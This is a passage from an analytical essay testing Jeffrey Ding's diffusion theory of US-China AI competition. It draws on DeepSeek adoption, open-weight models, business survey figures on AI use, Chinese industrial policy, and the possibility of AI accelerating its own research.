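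The American response to the original Sputnik also suggests that such alarms can do some good. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, less than a year after the launch. The Act funded loans for college students, fellowships for graduate students, the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages in schools, and vocational courses for technicians. Much of this was what Ding calls skill infrastructure. Americans had overestimated the Soviet Union's technological prospects, but their alarm helped to produce the kind of policy he recommends.

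The Act also suggests an answer to Drezner's complaint that Ding leaves out politics. Fear of a rival may create the political support that wider technical education otherwise lacks. Such fear is not essential, since Ding told ChinaTalk that the land-grant universities, which Congress began to support in 1862, helped build America's strength in mechanical engineering. Nor does fear reliably lead to broad training, since Sputnik also led to the race to the moon. Ding complained in 2023 that the American government usually responded to any strategic technology by spending more on research. By his theory, alarm about DeepSeek would do the United States much more good if it led Congress to fund community colleges and assistance for small firms as well as laboratories.

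## Has the evidence since 2025 borne Ding out?

Ding's view implies that China would find it harder to use AI throughout its economy than to build it, and that the economic gains would come slowly in any country. The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. Business surveys don't show the large gap between China and the United States that his older figures suggest, though few measure how well firms use AI. Most American firms that have adopted AI still use it in only a few parts of their business, which fits his expectation of slow gains.

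### Who took up DeepSeek's model

Large Chinese companies adopted R1 within weeks. Gordon reported in March 2025 that the carmaker BYD and the appliance maker Midea were hurrying to build DeepSeek's model into their products. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, offered it to more than a billion users. Telecoms companies began promoting the model after President Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with business leaders that February. Other technology and consumer companies followed, and then local officials took it up.

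This adoption was fast, but BYD and Tencent can hire all the engineers they need, and Ding never doubted that such firms could use AI. Adding a chatbot to a car or a messaging app also changes what the customer gets, but not necessarily how the company works. Ding is more interested in whether a small manufacturer in an inland province can produce more with the same workers.

DeepSeek's decision to publish its models may do more for such a manufacturer. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays no licence fee, keeps its confidential data in-house, and can't have its access cut off by a supplier. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), many companies now pay for the leading models only for complex work and give routine tasks to cheap open-weight ones. Gordon found that Chinese officials backed open models partly to widen adoption.

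USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the congressional commission that Ding advised in 2023, describes how this adoption can lead to more adoption. Developers who use an open model also modify it, and their versions attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 such versions on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The paper suggests that using AI in Chinese factories and robots could also produce data that American companies would find hard to get.

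Open-weight models are hard to treat as a Chinese advantage because anyone can download them. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen and that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups prefer to build on Chinese models. If a small business in Iowa can use Qwen as easily as one in Qinghai, publishing the model helps both countries, and the difference between them will depend on which has the people to put it to use.

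Ding thinks the United States has more of those people, but Gordon quotes a contrary opinion from Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant. Triolo said that chief executives were "blown away" by graduates of China's second-, third- and fourth-tier universities, and that American universities could not supply such people in the same numbers. This is only an impression, but it concerns the ordinary engineers who matter most in Ding's theory. Ding's own count of universities with a researcher at a leading AI conference would miss many of them.

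### Plans and adoption figures

The Chinese government now has an explicit policy of spreading AI. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" initiative covering manufacturing, healthcare, transport, energy and other fields. Its targets are for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% around the end of the decade. Rhodium considers these targets vague and hard to measure. They are not targets for the share of firms that use AI in production, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards them. Eight government bodies, including the Ministry of Education, followed with a plan for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

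Surveys are a better guide than targets, although none uses the same question with a representative sample of firms in both countries. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a McKinsey survey of organisations in several regions. The best source for American firms is the government's own survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) summarises its results for the six months to early May. In Peking University's *Small businesses need more support for growth* (2026), the economist Zhang Xiaobo describes a long-running survey of small Chinese firms.

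| Businesses surveyed | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in Greater China | 56% | McKinsey, in CSIS |
| Organisations in North America | 57% | McKinsey, in CSIS |
| Chinese small and micro-businesses | about 25% | Peking University |
| All American firms | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| American firms with four or fewer employees | under 20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| American firms with 100–249 employees | 32% | U.S. Census Bureau |
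| American firms with 250 or more employees | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |

McKinsey found almost no difference between the two regions. But its North American figure is about three times the Census Bureau's figure for American firms, so McKinsey must have surveyed organisations that were unusually likely to use AI, or asked a looser question. Its survey is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary firms that concern Ding.

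The figures for small businesses are more of a problem for Ding. About a quarter of small Chinese firms used AI, compared with fewer than a fifth of the smallest American ones. The comparison is rough because the surveys define small firms differently and the Chinese one includes many unregistered self-employed people. In either country, a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement might count as a user. These figures can't establish that China is ahead, but they are hard to reconcile with a gap like the one he reported for cloud computing in 2018, when American firms were more than twice as likely to use it.

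Some of the apparent jump in American AI adoption since early 2025 comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, where it had previously asked only about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). With the new question, adoption among firms with fewer than 20 workers hardly moved between December 2025 and May 2026. In August the rate still ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest, according to Poleg's chart in *AI adoption by firm size*.

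### Use that changes production

Ding could reply that these surveys count any firm that uses AI, whereas his theory concerns firms that reorganise their work around it. This distinction is fair and applies to both countries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study using Census data from around the start of 2026, found that 57% of the American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales. Adoption reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, but such firms are a small part of the economy.

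The Chinese evidence of deeper use comes mostly from favourable examples. China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) mentions a company that used AI to inspect batteries on its production line and cut the defect rate from 0.3% to 0.05%. Unlike most of the chatbot use behind the article's headline, this changed production, but one company's result doesn't show that such use is widespread.

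Wei (2026), in *智赋制造 提质升级*, reports an official survey of 200 large, medium and small manufacturers in the eastern city of Hefei. It found that 44% had used AI to reduce their costs, by an average of 7.1%. If the other firms saved nothing, the average saving across all 200 would be about 3%, which would be impressive for such a new technology. But Hefei is hardly typical, because it is a national centre for speech recognition and spent about 2.2 billion yuan supporting AI over five years. A similar survey in a poorer inland city would be a much better test of Ding's theory.

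Some of the most impressive Chinese statistics measure digital upgrades and automation in general, not AI adoption. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of major industrial firms had carried out digital upgrades by December 2025, but a factory can install sensors or accounting software without using any AI. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. That is only about a quarter more per person, and many such robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI.

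Even so, the robots are hard to reconcile with Ding's 2023 Senate testimony that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt them. Robots are expensive, and a factory has to rearrange its work to use them. A country with two million of them evidently has many engineers who can fit new machinery into production, which is a large part of what Ding means by diffusion capacity.

Smaller Chinese firms still have trouble with AI. The Shanghai government's *New initiative helps SMEs better leverage AI agents* (2026) lists the main barriers as worries about data security, the unpredictable cost of running models, and the difficulty of learning to use the more valuable products. Free models help with the first but do little about the others. An executive from the AI company SenseTime proposed that trade associations assemble standard packages that small firms could use with little trial and error. In Ding's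 historical cases, engineers did this work, turning early experience into standard methods.

### Deployment and demand

In Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026), the economist Diana Choyleva argues that this kind of gradual improvement will add up to an industrial advantage for China. Choyleva sees the United States as betting on a breakthrough while China spreads "good-enough AI" through factories, logistics and clinics. American export controls do less to prevent this, because mass adoption can rely on less advanced chips. Choyleva cites reports that a state-backed firm in Shanghai has begun producing machines to make such chips, though nobody has yet shown that the machines work at commercial scale.

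Choyleva accepts Ding's main premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about China. Chan's article for Brookings similarly describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, delivery drones and robots. Both describe China's aims convincingly, but neither shows that China has achieved them in ordinary firms. Chan's evidence of adoption is mainly that developers around the world download Chinese models more than American ones, which is little evidence of whether ordinary Chinese firms, such as a workshop in Qinghai, use AI.

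In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the Stanford economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu argue that China's economic system will prevent it from benefiting from AI. They compare DeepSeek to Sputnik, as an isolated success of the kind a powerful party-state can produce. An industrial revolution also needs strong demand for a long series of innovations, they say. American wages are high, so firms want to automate and consumers can afford their products. China has weak demand, too much industrial capacity and falling prices, which they attribute to the state's control of resources that would otherwise go to households and entrepreneurs.

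The Peking University survey supports part of this argument. Zhang found that weak demand was the main problem for small businesses, and that many could not raise prices even though their costs were rising. But he also found that many responded by working longer hours and adopting digital tools. Firms that can't raise prices have a strong reason to cut costs, so weak demand may speed up AI adoption while reducing the profits from it. China also installed its two million robots even though its wages were much lower than America's. Guo and Xu are more persuasive about the size of the eventual gains than about the speed of adoption, because a factory that can make more goods with the same workers gains little if it can't sell the extra goods.

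They go too far in claiming that no industrial revolution has begun outside "advanced democratic capitalism". Few people in Britain could vote when cotton mills and ironworks were transforming its economy. Japan, which Ding uses as his example of failed diffusion, was a rich capitalist democracy.

In early 2026, Ding emphasised American mistakes. He told the South China Morning Post that the United States should prepare for a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, with no obvious finish line, rather than an "innovation sprint" towards a single all-powerful AI system. He welcomed the recognition in President Trump's AI action plan that slow adoption was a problem. But he thought the administration had, on the whole, harmed America's long-term ability to spread AI much more than it had helped, and compared the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". A diffusion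 deficit in China therefore doesn't guarantee an American victory, since the United States can damage the institutions that gave it an advantage.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Ding expects a marathon because he thinks AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The main objection is that AI may soon do AI research. Each generation of models would help to build the next, and the leading country could gain a lead that others never close. The host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast raised this objection with Ding in April 2025, using the image of a data centre full of geniuses.

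Ding answered that even brilliant machines would only produce new ideas. People in hospitals, factories and schools would still have to turn those ideas into something useful, which he expected to be slower and harder than AI companies think. By then, he argued, other countries would have brilliant machines of their own, just as they had acquired their own electric generators. He thought it "fairly unlikely" that a small lead would become an unassailable one.

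Ding acknowledged that he isn't a technical expert and that his prediction could be wrong. He based it on what happened in past industrial revolutions, an approach he calls the outside view, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People who build AI can take an inside view based on what they see each day. Ding was also influenced by the researcher Eric Drexler, who expected AI to develop as many specialised services, such as one for inspecting a factory's products and another for driving, rather than one system that does everything. Companies now give general models long and complex jobs, which partly contradicts that expectation, but Rhodium finds that they still adapt cheaper models to routine tasks.

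So far rivals have stayed close, as Ding expected. In April, Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). In July, Fortune (2026) judged a model from Meituan, a food-delivery company, to be as good as American models released in February. Meituan said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. The same month, DW reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key tests.

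A gap of several months would also matter more if research sped up. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a laboratory six months behind would be missing what used to be eighteen months of work. Ding said in 2025 that such scenarios made sense "in Google Docs and in speculation" but lacked evidence. There is now some evidence, as Rhodium says the leading laboratories are beginning to use their own models to speed up work on the next ones, which it considers an early form of self-improvement. This doesn't show how much faster research has become, or whether the leader will pull away from its rivals.

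If the acceleration goes far enough, Ding's reply about applying new ideas has a serious weakness, because he assumes that human engineers will do the applying and that a country needs decades to train enough of them. AI that could do almost any expert's job could also adapt itself to a factory or write the software a small clinic needs. The supply of engineering labor would then depend largely on the supply of chips to run the AI. Guo and Xu put America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, so the United States would still have the advantage, but because of its computing power rather than its universities. Some delays would remain, since people would still have to rebuild factories, change regulations and decide what to trust to a machine.

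### How quickly the gains are arriving

Ding accepted in 2025 that software can spread faster than power lines. But he also cited OECD research, attributing it from memory to Andrews and colleagues, which found that other firms now take longer to catch up with the leading firms in their country. The stalled adoption among small American firms fits that finding, although six months is a short period to judge from.

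AI has spread quickly among the organisations that McKinsey surveys. CSIS reports that the share using it rose from 19% to 56% in Greater China and from 16% to 57% in North America. Microsoft, which sells AI, claims that no general-purpose technology has ever spread faster. But a firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and these figures don't measure how much it benefits.

Ding thinks the gains from AI depend on slower changes. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he recalled that computers were everywhere before they raised measured productivity, because firms first had to reorganise and people had to learn new skills. The many American firms that use AI in only a few functions may be at a similar stage.

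Some factories in Hefei already report lower costs, which is a reason to expect a shorter wait for productivity gains than the four decades electricity took. But savings in one favoured city fall far short of higher productivity across a national economy, and surveys of adoption can't show how long that will take.

Ding's argument can hold even if AI's economic gains take less than forty years to arrive. If they take ten years and Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind, both countries will have the technology for most of that time, and the country that uses it better can still overtake the one that invented it. His argument would fail if AI transformed the economy before a rival could close that gap. AI that speeds up AI research might make that possible, but the evidence from businesses doesn't yet show it happening.
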